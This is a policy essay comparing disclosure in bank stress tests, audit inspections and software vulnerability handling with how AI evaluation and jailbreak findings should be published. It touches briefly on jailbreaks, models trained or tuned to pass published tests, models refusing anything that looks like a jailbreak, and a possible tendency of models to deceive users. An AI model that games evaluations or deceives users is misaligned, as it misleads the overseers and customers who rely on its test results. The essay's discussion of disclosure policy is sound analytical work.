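Goldstein and Sapra (2014) reviewed the possible drawbacks of publishing stress test results. Publication can set off bank runs and make it harder for banks to share risks. Suppose lenders will fund any bank they expect to be worth at least 50. Five banks are worth 80 and five are worth 30, but only the regulator knows which are which. The average is 55, so lenders fund all ten. If the regulator publishes the values, the five weak banks lose their funding and may fail.

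Now suppose a recession lowers the value of the strong banks to 60. The average falls to 45, and lenders won't fund any bank. Publishing every value would save the five strong banks, but the regulator can save seven by passing those five and two of the weak ones and failing the other three. Lenders know that a bank with a pass is worth about 51 on average, so they fund all seven.

Goldstein and Leitner (2018) found that a regulator may do best to disclose nothing in normal times and part of what it knows in bad times. Pierre Chaigneau similarly concludes in the Smith School of Business' *Stress Tests* that regulators should hold back information about individual banks when most are healthy and release it when a crisis threatens the whole system.

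This argument doesn't carry over well to AI. A vague grade may help a weak bank keep its funding until it recovers, but it does nothing to make a dangerous model safer. Fleeing depositors can ruin a bank for everyone, whereas customers who abandon a model don't make it more dangerous for those who stay. The closest equivalent to a run in AI would be a rush of attackers to exploit a published weakness, which might justify withholding the details of an attack but not a test score.

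Another drawback of disclosure in Goldstein and Sapra's review applies more directly to AI. Banks that know the market will see their results may choose investments that look good in the recession the test simulates, even if they would do badly in a different one. AI developers can likewise train a model for a published test, which is a reason to keep the questions secret even if the scores are public.

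Some former officials favor partial or delayed disclosure of supervisors' findings. As vice chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, Thomas Hoenig proposed that large banks disclose significant examination findings, such as weak control systems, along with management's explanation, according to the ABA Banking Journal. Bill Dudley, a former president of the New York Fed, suggested in 2024 that supervisors' findings become public after six months. Future of Capitalism's *Dudley Pushes Transparency in Bank Regulation* (2024) objects that a fixed delay would tempt insiders to trade before the release date, and that publication could still frighten depositors if the bank hadn't fixed the problem by then.

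### The two-part audit inspection report

After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect firms that audit listed companies. These firms had previously relied on peer review, as SOC auditors still do. The board inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) says the board publishes more than 150 reports a year and is the only US regulator with inspection powers that must by law publish a report on every inspection.

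Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and read the working papers. Part I of the report, which the board publishes immediately, describes audits in which the inspectors think the firm didn't have enough evidence for its opinion. It doesn't name the clients or give the firm an overall grade. Inspectors don't choose the audits at random, so readers can't treat the share of inspected audits with problems as the firm's general error rate.

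Part II contains criticisms of the firm's system of quality control, such as how partners supervise junior staff or how the firm checks that its auditors are independent of their clients. The board keeps these criticisms private at first. The firm has 12 months from the date of the report to fix the problems and show the board what it has done. If the board is satisfied, the law forbids it to publish the criticisms. If not, the board publishes any criticisms the firm failed to address, though the firm can first ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to review the decision.

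The threat of publication gives the firm a reason to fix a problem even though nobody else knows about it yet. Suppose a repair costs $5 million and publication would cost the firm $8 million in lost business. The firm will make the repair, and its clients will never read the criticism. If publication would cost only $2 million, the threat is too weak to prompt the repair.

Nagy (2014) found that audit firms lost market share after the board published their Part II criticisms. Part I seems to matter less, at least for some firms. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* cites a 2010 study by Lennox and Pittman that found no significant loss of market share after unfavorable inspection reports. Clients may pay more attention to Part II because its release means the firm had a problem and didn't fix it within a year. Nagy's result therefore doesn't show how much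 business a firm would lose if the board published its criticisms immediately.

There is some evidence that after a firm's Part II criticisms become public, its fees fall but the quality of its audits rises. It is harder to measure how well the threat of publication works on other firms, because the board never publishes the criticisms that they fix in time. The threat may also be weaker than it looks, because clients sometimes seem to know about the criticisms before their release. Unlike a bank, an audit firm is allowed to tell its clients what the private part says, and a large client can ask.

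Publication can also come very late. The board released the Part II criticisms from KPMG's 2014 and 2015 inspections in January 2019, so companies choosing an auditor at that point were reading about the firm's quality controls as they had been several years earlier.

KPMG was also at the center of the worst known case of gaming the inspections. Former PCAOB employees who had joined the firm obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, so KPMG could recheck them beforehand. In *Economic Consequences of Auditor Reputation Loss*, McKenna, Pevzner and colleagues used trial transcripts to identify the clients involved and found that more clients left after the scandal became public in 2017.

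In September 2026 a CLS Blue Sky Blog post questioned whether the recent inspection results of the four largest audit firms were too good to be true, and gave reasons to suspect that the inspection program was under pressure to be lenient. Whether or not the suspicion is right, outsiders could raise it because they had years of published reports to compare. Bank examiners' grades are not published, so outsiders could not use them to notice if examiners all became more lenient.

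### Regulation FD and a listed AI developer

Listed US companies must also follow Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), which the SEC adopted in 2000 to stop companies from giving some investors important information before others. It applies when a company gives material nonpublic information to market professionals, such as brokers and fund managers, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it. Information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must publish the information at the same time if the disclosure is intentional, or promptly, usually within 24 hours, if it is accidental.

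The rule exempts people who expressly agree to keep the information confidential and those who already owe the company a duty of confidence, such as its lawyers.

Suppose a listed AI developer finds that its model recommends dangerous drug doses more often than it had thought, and warns the hospitals that use the model. Regulation FD normally wouldn't apply, because hospitals aren't among the recipients it covers. It might apply if the developer warned a bank that used the model and also managed investment funds, but not if the bank had agreed to keep the warning confidential. The developer could therefore keep sharing bad results privately, and would have one more reason to make every customer sign a confidentiality agreement.

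Regulation FD doesn't require recipients to promise not to trade. But a customer who sold the developer's shares because of a confidential test report could break insider trading law, so a careful developer would ask for that promise too. Sharing a bad result with more customers gives more people a chance to trade on it illegally, so some developers may prefer to publish the result or share it with fewer customers.

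Laws against misleading investors could constrain the developer more. It doesn't have to publish every important fact at once, but it can't tell investors that the model is safe for hospitals while telling hospitals that it isn't. Federal appeals courts have also allowed investors to sue companies that described a risk as hypothetical when the harm had already happened. A general warning that "our models may make errors" might not protect a developer that already knew about the drug doses.

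These questions became more pressing when Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. In the filing, Anthropic warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) criticizes the filing for including little about risks to people other than investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also argues that the filing plays down the danger and mentions existential risk only briefly.

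Securities law partly explains this emphasis, because it mainly concerns what matters to investors. A reasonable investor might not care about harm to strangers that the developer would never have to pay for, so a stock-market listing alone does little to reveal such harm. Congress could require more disclosure, as it did when it made mining companies include their safety records in their financial reports.

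### Powers that AI evaluators lack

Confidential supervision can work in banking because supervisors can act on what they find. They can enter a bank, demand its records and order it to raise capital or stop a risky activity. They can remove its managers and, in the worst case, have it closed. The PCAOB can demand an audit firm's working papers, fine the firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

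Most AI evaluators have none of a bank examiner's powers. METR and Apollo Research, for example, can test only what a developer agrees to show them, and they can recommend a fix but can't order one. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a commitment to let evaluators work inside the company. That could give them access closer to a bank examiner's, but it would still depend on Anthropic's permission.

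Bank supervisors also have a long record to learn from. Researchers have compared thousands of old grades with later bank failures and found that a grade becomes much less informative within months. AI evaluators have no such record, so it is harder to know how much to trust a confidential verdict, even from a very capable evaluator.

A confidential rating can lead a bank to shrink by several percent because the supervisor that issues it has power over the bank. An AI evaluator has no such power, so its confidential findings lead only to the changes the developer is willing to make. Publication is often the only pressure the evaluator can apply, and contracts that require the developer's approval before publication remove that pressure. The PCAOB's arrangement would face the same difficulty in AI, since someone would need the authority to decide that a fix was inadequate and to publish the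 criticism over the developer's objections.

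## Security research on publishing or withholding weaknesses

Like an AI evaluator, someone who finds a flaw in a company's software usually can't order the company to fix it but can tell the public. Security researchers have argued for decades about when to disclose flaws publicly, and a few studies have measured what happens after disclosure.

### From full disclosure to deadlines

Under full disclosure, the finder publishes the flaw at once, with enough detail for anyone to check it. Customers can protect themselves and the vendor has to respond, but attackers also learn about the flaw, often before a fix exists. Under secrecy, the finder tells only the vendor, or nobody. Researchers who reported flaws privately in the 1990s often complained that vendors ignored them or threatened to sue, so some turned to full disclosure.

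The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a set time or a fix. The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that relays reports to vendors, normally publishes after 45 days whether or not the vendor has a patch. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the vendor releases a patch in that time, the team generally holds back the technical details for another 30 days so users can install it. The deadline serves the same purpose as the 12 months the PCAOB gives audit firms, because a vendor that fixes the flaw in time can avoid most of the embarrassment.

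Ideally, only the people who could fix a flaw would know about it. In a post for the LSE, Ransbotham and Mitra, two professors of information systems, give four reasons why this rarely works: people don't divide neatly into defenders and attackers, secrets leak, fixes take a long time to reach every affected system, and some attackers may already have found the flaw.

### Faster patches and earlier attacks

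*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) used records from CERT and SecurityFocus, a website that catalogued flaws. It found that disclosing a flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if disclosure raised a vendor's daily chance of releasing a patch from 2% to 5%, the average wait would fall from 50 days to 20.

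Vendors also patched severe flaws faster. They responded more slowly to flaws that CERT had not disclosed, so who discloses a flaw seems to matter. However, a flaw that attackers are already using is both more likely to become public and more urgent to patch, so disclosure itself may explain only part of the difference in patching speed.

An earlier, skeptical paper, *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, pointed out that there was no good evidence that embarrassment leads vendors to write more secure software. Arora and colleagues only partly answer this objection, because a vendor can patch its flaws faster without making fewer of them.

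Mitra and Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compares attacks on flaws made public through full disclosure with attacks on flaws whose finders used a more limited process. It uses 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems, which watch a company's network for signs of an attack, at 960 firms. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to Bhattacharya's summary of the paper. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more firms. Firms that had not yet been attacked also faced a higher risk of a first attack on any given day.

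But the total number of attacks was about the same, because attacks that followed full disclosure also ended sooner. Mitra and Ransbotham infer that publication made companies defend themselves faster, and that attackers moved on once their attacks stopped working. In the LSE post, they say the results don't necessarily favor limited disclosure.

The alerts recorded attempts rather than successful break-ins, so the study can't show which kind of disclosure did less harm. A hundred attempts will succeed about 80 times if 80% of the targets are unprotected, but only about 20 times if 20% are. Detection systems are also better at recognizing known attacks, so the data probably leave out some attacks on flaws that were still secret.

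Full disclosure had a larger effect when many flaws came out at about the same time, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overstretched security teams. AI models that find flaws in bulk could make such periods more common.

Most of the danger may come soon after publication. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* cites research by Browne and colleagues in which the total number of exploits grew roughly with the square root of the time since disclosure. At that rate, half of the first year's exploits happen in the first three months, so a patch ready on the day of publication is much more useful than a later one.

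Together, these findings support publishing weaknesses after a deadline more strongly than publishing them immediately or keeping them secret. A vendor that expects publication has a reason to write a patch quickly, and the patch protects users during the weeks when attacks are most common. But neither study compared deadlines of different lengths, so they don't show whether 45 days is better than 90.

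### How AI weaknesses differ from software flaws

A programmer can often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines of code. A model's behavior depends on billions of numbers set during training, and developers usually can't trace a failure to a few of them. They can add a filter or train the model to refuse a known jailbreak, but a slightly different version may still work. If the weakness is a tendency to deceive users, there may be no reliable fix. A 90-day deadline would then pass with the weakness still there, and the finder would have to decide again whether to publish.

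If a model runs on the developer's own servers, a new filter protects every user at once, whereas users of ordinary software have to install a patch. Many jailbreaks might therefore need a shorter delay before publication than software flaws do. Jailbreaks of open-weight models, which anyone can download, might need a longer delay because the developer can't update copies that other people hold.

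An attack may also work on several companies' models. If the finder tells only one developer, the others remain exposed, but telling all of them increases the risk of a leak. Chipmakers faced this problem with Meltdown and Spectre, flaws that affected processors from several companies. Researchers reported them in 2017, and the companies agreed to announce them on January 9, 2018. The announcement came six days early, after outsiders noticed unusual software changes and started guessing at the reason.

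Publishing a test can spoil it for later models, whereas publishing a software flaw doesn't make the next flaw harder to find. Suppose a model can answer 60% of a test's questions without having seen them, but 30% of the questions were in its training data with their answers. If it memorized those answers and gets 60% of the remaining questions right, it will score 72%. Developers can also train against an automated judge once they know how it works. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that most public benchmarks have "near-zero longevity".

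Keeping weaknesses secret can also cause harm. A hospital that doesn't know about a weakness can't work around it, and other developers can't check whether their models share it. Attackers may find it anyway. If an attacker has a 5% chance of discovering a weakness independently each month, the chance of discovery within a year is 46%. Nobody has a good estimate of the monthly rate for AI models, but it could easily be higher than 5%, because finding many jailbreaks takes only an account and patience.

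### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a reporting system for AI like the one in software security. Researchers would use a standard form to describe a flaw and how to reproduce it, and would follow agreed rules on acceptable testing. Developers would run disclosure programs that accept many kinds of flaws, not only security holes, and would give legal protection to researchers who follow the rules. Researchers need this protection because those who test a model's safeguards without permission may break the developer's terms of service and lose access.

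They also want shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone the flaw affects. For a jailbreak that works on several models, this would include the developers of all those models, and possibly companies that have built products on them. Arora and colleagues' finding about CERT gives some reason to think an established coordinator would get faster responses from developers than a researcher acting alone.

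Such a system would still need deadlines. Without them, a developer could accept every report and fix nothing, and a researcher who had promised to stay silent until the developer agreed to publication would have no way to respond.

### Who should see a biological-risk evaluation

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the contents of an evaluation by who should see them. The forum, an association of leading AI developers, based the tiers on discussions with experts. It wants to avoid information hazards, where a detail helps someone cause harm, and attention hazards, where publicity alerts someone to a way of causing it.

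| Tier | Readers | What they see |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The research question, general methods, participants' backgrounds, models tested, harmless example tasks, main findings and limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers and key vendors | Full descriptions of the threats, detailed methods and analysis, and techniques for drawing out a model's abilities |
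| Private | The developer, and evaluators or government agencies that need the information | Specific weaknesses, training data and private test sets |

The forum would let evaluators share a specific weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. Deadlines in software security are usually much shorter. The forum also presents the time limit as optional, so a developer that adopted the tiers could keep an unfixed weakness private indefinitely.

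Some of the public items can become private if the results are bad. For example, evaluators would normally name the models they tested, but not a model with a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. The forum also says that evaluators should name a model if it is already public, because outside experts could help reduce the risk. It is unclear which rule should take priority when a released model has a dangerous weakness.

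Choosing what to publish based on the results creates a version of the problem Dye described. If evaluators name the models that do well and omit the ones that do badly, readers who know this rule may guess what an omission means, while readers who don't will see mostly good news. An evaluator could avoid this by committing before the test to publish a headline finding whatever it is, but would then sometimes have to publish one it would rather keep private.

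According to the Frontier Model Forum, some experts want more transparency when a developer claims that its model can't do something dangerous. This makes sense because readers need to know how hard the testers tried, and a model that really lacks the ability gives attackers little to exploit. When a model does cross a danger threshold, evaluators might publish little more than the overall risk level. Readers may need less evidence to believe bad news a developer reports about itself, although critics sometimes suspect developers of exaggerating dangers to advertise a model's abilities.

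The middle tier works only if trusted readers keep the information secret. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that outside evaluators could leak ways around a model's safeguards, or unintentionally carry what they learn at one company to another. The researchers think developers can probably manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of which files each evaluator opened and on-site reading rooms. Encrypted evaluation might eventually reduce the need for trust.

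### What MLCommons publishes about jailbreaks

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, tests how well models withstand known jailbreaks. In its October 2026 benchmark, it gave eight open-weight models 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, first in plain form and then with jailbreaks. On average, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

MLCommons publishes an overall grade for each model and how much its safety changes under attack. It reports results by kind of harm and by broad category of attack only as averages across all eight models. It also publishes its scoring rules and the error rates of its automated judge. It withholds the attacks and the code that applies them, partly to avoid helping attackers and partly to stop developers from training models to pass this test.

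In the benchmark's results, three of the larger models already gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the plain requests, a pattern that could come from such training. Maple and colleagues say these models may be truly robust, may have failed to understand the altered requests, or may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak even when the content is harmless. The automated judge may also have made mistakes. A customer who saw only the published scores couldn't tell which explanation was right.

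MLCommons shares the full evidence only with authorized auditors and trusted researchers. So far, one of its member organizations has reviewed the attack code. Maple's coauthors include employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia, which all make open-weight models, so outsiders have good reason to ask who gets access and whether reviewers can disagree publicly.

Because nobody can take back a published result, Maple and colleagues assessed each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause. They reached different conclusions about two very sensitive subjects. For weapons that kill indiscriminately, they expect never to publish more detail than averages across models, because specialized knowledge is one of the main things attackers lack. For child sexual exploitation, they expect future versions to give each model's result, because child-safety experts told them that organizations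 responding to this abuse would find that information valuable.

MLCommons withholds each model's results on every kind of harm, including the less dangerous ones, because it can't yet attach proper margins of error to them. If a model gave unsafe responses to 6 of the 24 plain requests about one kind of harm, the 95% confidence interval for its rate of unsafe responses would run from about 12% to 45%, even if the judge never made a mistake. The actual judge made more errors than MLCommons considers acceptable and tended to label safe responses as unsafe. A company could have trouble recovering from a false report that its model helps people commit violent crimes. Such unreliable results are a good reason to delay publication, but only until the measurements improve, and MLCommons says it will publish the results once it can report their margins of error.

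### Hiding a method and hiding a finding

Customers often need to know a finding, which helps an attacker much less than the method behind it. The method can save an attacker weeks of work, and most customers have little use for it. Developers and evaluators should therefore justify withholding each one separately, including when they redact a risk report. In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial that makes this distinction. About a week after reporting a flaw, it publishes the vendor's name, the affected product and the deadline, but keeps the technical details private.

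Publishing even a bare finding carries some risk. Stewart and Cross (2013), in *Lessons Learned*, discuss whether to announce that attackers are already exploiting a particular flaw. An announcement helps defenders decide what to fix first, but other attackers learn that the flaw is worth their time. The case for withholding a finding is strongest when it would greatly narrow an attacker's search and defenders couldn't yet act on it. Sparing the developer embarrassment is not a good enough reason to withhold a finding.

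In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said publicly that it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic restricted access to selected organizations, which could use the model to secure their software through a program called Project Glasswing. This resembled coordinated disclosure, except that defenders got early access to a tool that finds flaws instead of early notice of one flaw. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Organizations in the program therefore had a head start of about two months, during which other organizations knew about the risk but couldn't use the model to prepare for it.

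The restriction also made Anthropic's claim harder to check. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

Anthropic was more open in July about weaknesses its researchers had used the same model to find in cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical methods that keep online data private. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another that worked on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use, so secrecy would have protected very little. Publication also allowed others to check the work. *Some notes about Anthropic's new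 results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can test the HAWK result by running the attack code for a few hours. The AES result is harder to verify. A machine-checked proof helps, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

Far more was at stake in December. Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, which said that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. The companies didn't name the algorithms or describe their methods. They said that there was no immediate threat to the public, and they urged everyone to move faster to "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics and don't have these weaknesses. (Cryptographers designed those standards to withstand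 future quantum computers.)

The companies had a strong case for hiding the methods. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so nobody can patch them, and organizations have to replace the affected algorithms system by system. Two companies found the weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too. That makes it more urgent to warn people and less likely that secrecy will last.

It is harder to judge whether the names of the algorithms should have been hidden. A hostile government that knew the names could point its own AI models at those algorithms. But defenders need the names to decide which systems to replace first, and they can already act on them by switching to the new standards. How much a name would help an attacker depends on details outsiders don't have, such as the number of plausible candidates.

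This secrecy left an "information vacuum" that people filled with increasingly alarming speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks away from being vulnerable, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. Anthropic added to the confusion by publishing separate research on post-quantum algorithms that week. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that panic is an expensive way to carry out major upgrades, and that the government should brief cryptographers and let them talk.

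Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that a second government had confirmed part of this account two days before the joint statement. The technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in current use, but that he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and it wouldn't name the algorithms either. The public therefore had somewhat better reason to believe that the weaknesses were real, but still couldn't check how serious they were.

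Governments may also restrict the research itself. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the US National Security Agency has already made the AI companies shut down their cryptography research and has proposed rules for future work. In their joint statement, the companies argue that slowing such research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

In coordinated disclosure, the parties normally agree on when to publish the details, but the joint statement gives no date. Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. Britain's timetable allows until the end of 2030 for even the highest-priority systems, so a publication date that is safe for the two companies could still be too early for many other organizations.

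## What AI developers must disclose and what they disclose in practice

AI developers increasingly have legal duties to disclose what their tests find, whereas people who find software flaws mostly set their own deadlines for publishing them. The fullest account of an AI developer's results usually goes to a regulator, and the public gets a summary. Some developers publish much more than the law requires, while others publish almost nothing.

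### What European law gives each audience

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, to provide different information to three audiences, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. Developers must keep technical documentation that includes evaluation results and, on request, give it to national authorities or the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. They must prepare separate documentation for companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. They must also publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

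The Act's annexes list the minimum contents of both sets of documents. For models that pose "systemic risk", meaning they could cause harm on a very large scale, authorities are entitled to a detailed description of the evaluation methods and results, and of any red-teaming, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*. The list for business customers, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII*, includes the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture and licence, the maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the source of its training data, but not evaluation results.

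A customer could still argue that it is entitled to some test results. Article 53 requires the developer's documents to give companies that build the model into their own systems a good understanding of what it can and can't do. A company building a medical assistant could reasonably argue that it needs to know how often the model gets drug doses wrong to understand the model's limits. But the developer can protect its trade secrets, and a written description of the limits might satisfy the law without any test scores. The duty also doesn't cover customers that only use the model, such as a hospital that buys access to a chatbot.

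Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Those that don't follow it have to prove compliance another way. Under the version of the Code on artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers of models with systemic risk give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they put the model on the market. In the report, they explain why they consider the risks acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. They also include every evaluation result relevant to those risks, describe how they ran and scored the tests, and compare the risk with and without safeguards.

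They also provide at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. These samples let a reader notice, for example, that the questions were too easy or the scoring was wrong. Five random outputs have a 92% chance of including a fault that affects 40% of outputs, but only a 23% chance of including one that affects 5%, so the AI Office would need to ask for a larger sample to find rarer problems reliably.

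Developers can't redact the Model Report unless national security law requires it. They can deliver it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes they are acting in good faith and they send an interim version first. For their most capable models, they normally update the report at least every six months, and sooner if something seriously undermines their case that the risks are acceptable.

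Outside evaluators' reports get more protection. A developer includes them only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. The AI Office might therefore not see an evaluator's full reasoning, though the developer must still report the results of its own relevant tests.

The public is entitled to much less. Under the Code, developers must publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken a safeguard. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as a reference model that meets the Code's criteria. A developer could therefore follow the Code and publish nothing about a particular model's test results.

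The case for giving the AI Office more information than the public gets is fairly strong, because the AI Office can act on what it reads. The Commission's powers to request information, demand access to models and order recalls were due to start on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). These powers make the AI Office more like a bank supervisor than like METR. But they are only four months old, and outsiders who can't see the Model Reports will find it hard to judge how well the AI Office uses its powers.

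### State laws in the United States

California relies more on publication. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) records that the state enacted this frontier AI law on September 29, 2025. According to the law firm ZwillGen, all frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and disclose whether third-party evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report.

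Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but Glassman notes in *California's SB 53* that they must explain the redactions and keep the removed text for at least five years. Readers therefore know that something is missing and roughly why, and an investigator who later doubts the explanation could check it against the retained text.

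Other information goes only to the state. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another agreed schedule. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or sooner if someone is in imminent danger. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that these incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists and researchers can't obtain them through records requests. The state can share them with its legislature, the governor and the federal government.

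Outsiders have the fewest other sources of information about internal use, because they can't test a model that only the company's staff use, whereas anyone with an account can test a released one. But developers file only summaries with California, so the state may know much less about a model in internal use than the AI Office knows about one on the European market.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require the same published summaries as California, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Unlike the other two states, Illinois also requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. This duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

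The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has met its obligations under the law. Those obligations center on the developer's published safety framework, which is its policy for finding and controlling catastrophic risks. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have access to experts in frontier model safety. It can see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes under the law. The developer can pay for the audit but can't tie payment to the outcome, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other.

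Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the full report. The public usually gets much less from a SOC 2 examination. The published report must describe the auditor's methods, list the information it reviewed and disclose any conflicts of interest. If several developers' auditors turned in nearly identical reports, outsiders could notice without a leak.

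The law leaves some of the problems with SOC 2 unsolved. The developer still chooses its auditor. The state agency and the attorney general receive the same redacted report as the public, so the auditor is the only outsider certain to have seen the full evidence. An auditor can also confirm that a developer followed its framework without finding that the model is safe, so the audit's value depends on what the developer commits to in the framework.

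### Governments that don't publish their findings

No US federal law requires frontier developers to publish safety evaluations, but the government can still act against a model. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. The Future of Life Institute says the order was an export-control directive that cited national security. By September, the administration had also refused to publish its framework for AI security. A developer in dispute with the government would know its own test results, but customers who lost access to a model would have no public standard to compare it with.

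OpenAI told the institute that some evaluators prefer not to publish their full findings, citing some tests by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Removing the developer's control over publication would therefore not make every result public.

In China, developers may give the government information they don't publish. The country's rules for generative AI services require them to assess the security of their services and file information with regulators, and a national standard describes how to do the assessment. The standard is officially voluntary, but regulators use it to judge whether companies comply. The institute found no national rule, binding or recommended, that explicitly covers frontier risks such as help with biological weapons, so the filings probably don't contain many unpublished evaluations of those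 risks.

### What developers publish about their own tests

The Future of Life Institute compared nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available up to June 3, 2026. It collected public documents and sent each company a survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The French company Mistral came last with 0.33, and xAI and DeepSeek also failed.

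These grades measure more than transparency. The "Information Sharing" area includes whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A company could publish every test result it had and still lose marks for disagreeing with that call. Reviewers could also weigh the indicators however they liked. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say and can't easily tell a company with poor safety practices from one that doesn't disclose good ones.

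The evidence behind the grades is more informative. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all described detailed tests of whether their flagship models could help with biological weapons or hacking. xAI published some scores in both areas but didn't assign its model a risk level. The institute found no mention of such tests for DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3. Z.ai reported that its GLM-5 scored 43.2% on a hacking benchmark, but presented the score as evidence of the model's abilities rather than its risks.

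Some published evidence is about an earlier model. The institute found no uplift trials for any of the nine flagship models. These trials are controlled experiments that compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without an AI model's help. Anthropic had run them for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7. Google's most recent uplift evidence came from a laboratory trial that included Gemini 2.5 Pro, while its flagship was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Uplift trials are slow and expensive, so companies understandably don't repeat them for every release, but customers then have to guess how far the old results apply to the newest model.

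Disclosure by the leading US companies has improved since 2024 in at least one important respect. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) reviewed what companies said about models from that period to see whether each company had tested its model both with and without safeguards.

Readers need a model's evaluation results both with its safeguards on and with them off. Suppose a model gives useful answers to 2% of dangerous questions with its safeguards on. If it would answer 80% with them off, the public depends on those safeguards, and a good jailbreak would be serious. If it would answer only 3%, the model doesn't know much that is dangerous, and a jailbreak would matter far less. A reader who saw only the 2% couldn't tell these cases apart, and reporting only the 80% would make a well-protected model look as dangerous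 as an unprotected one.

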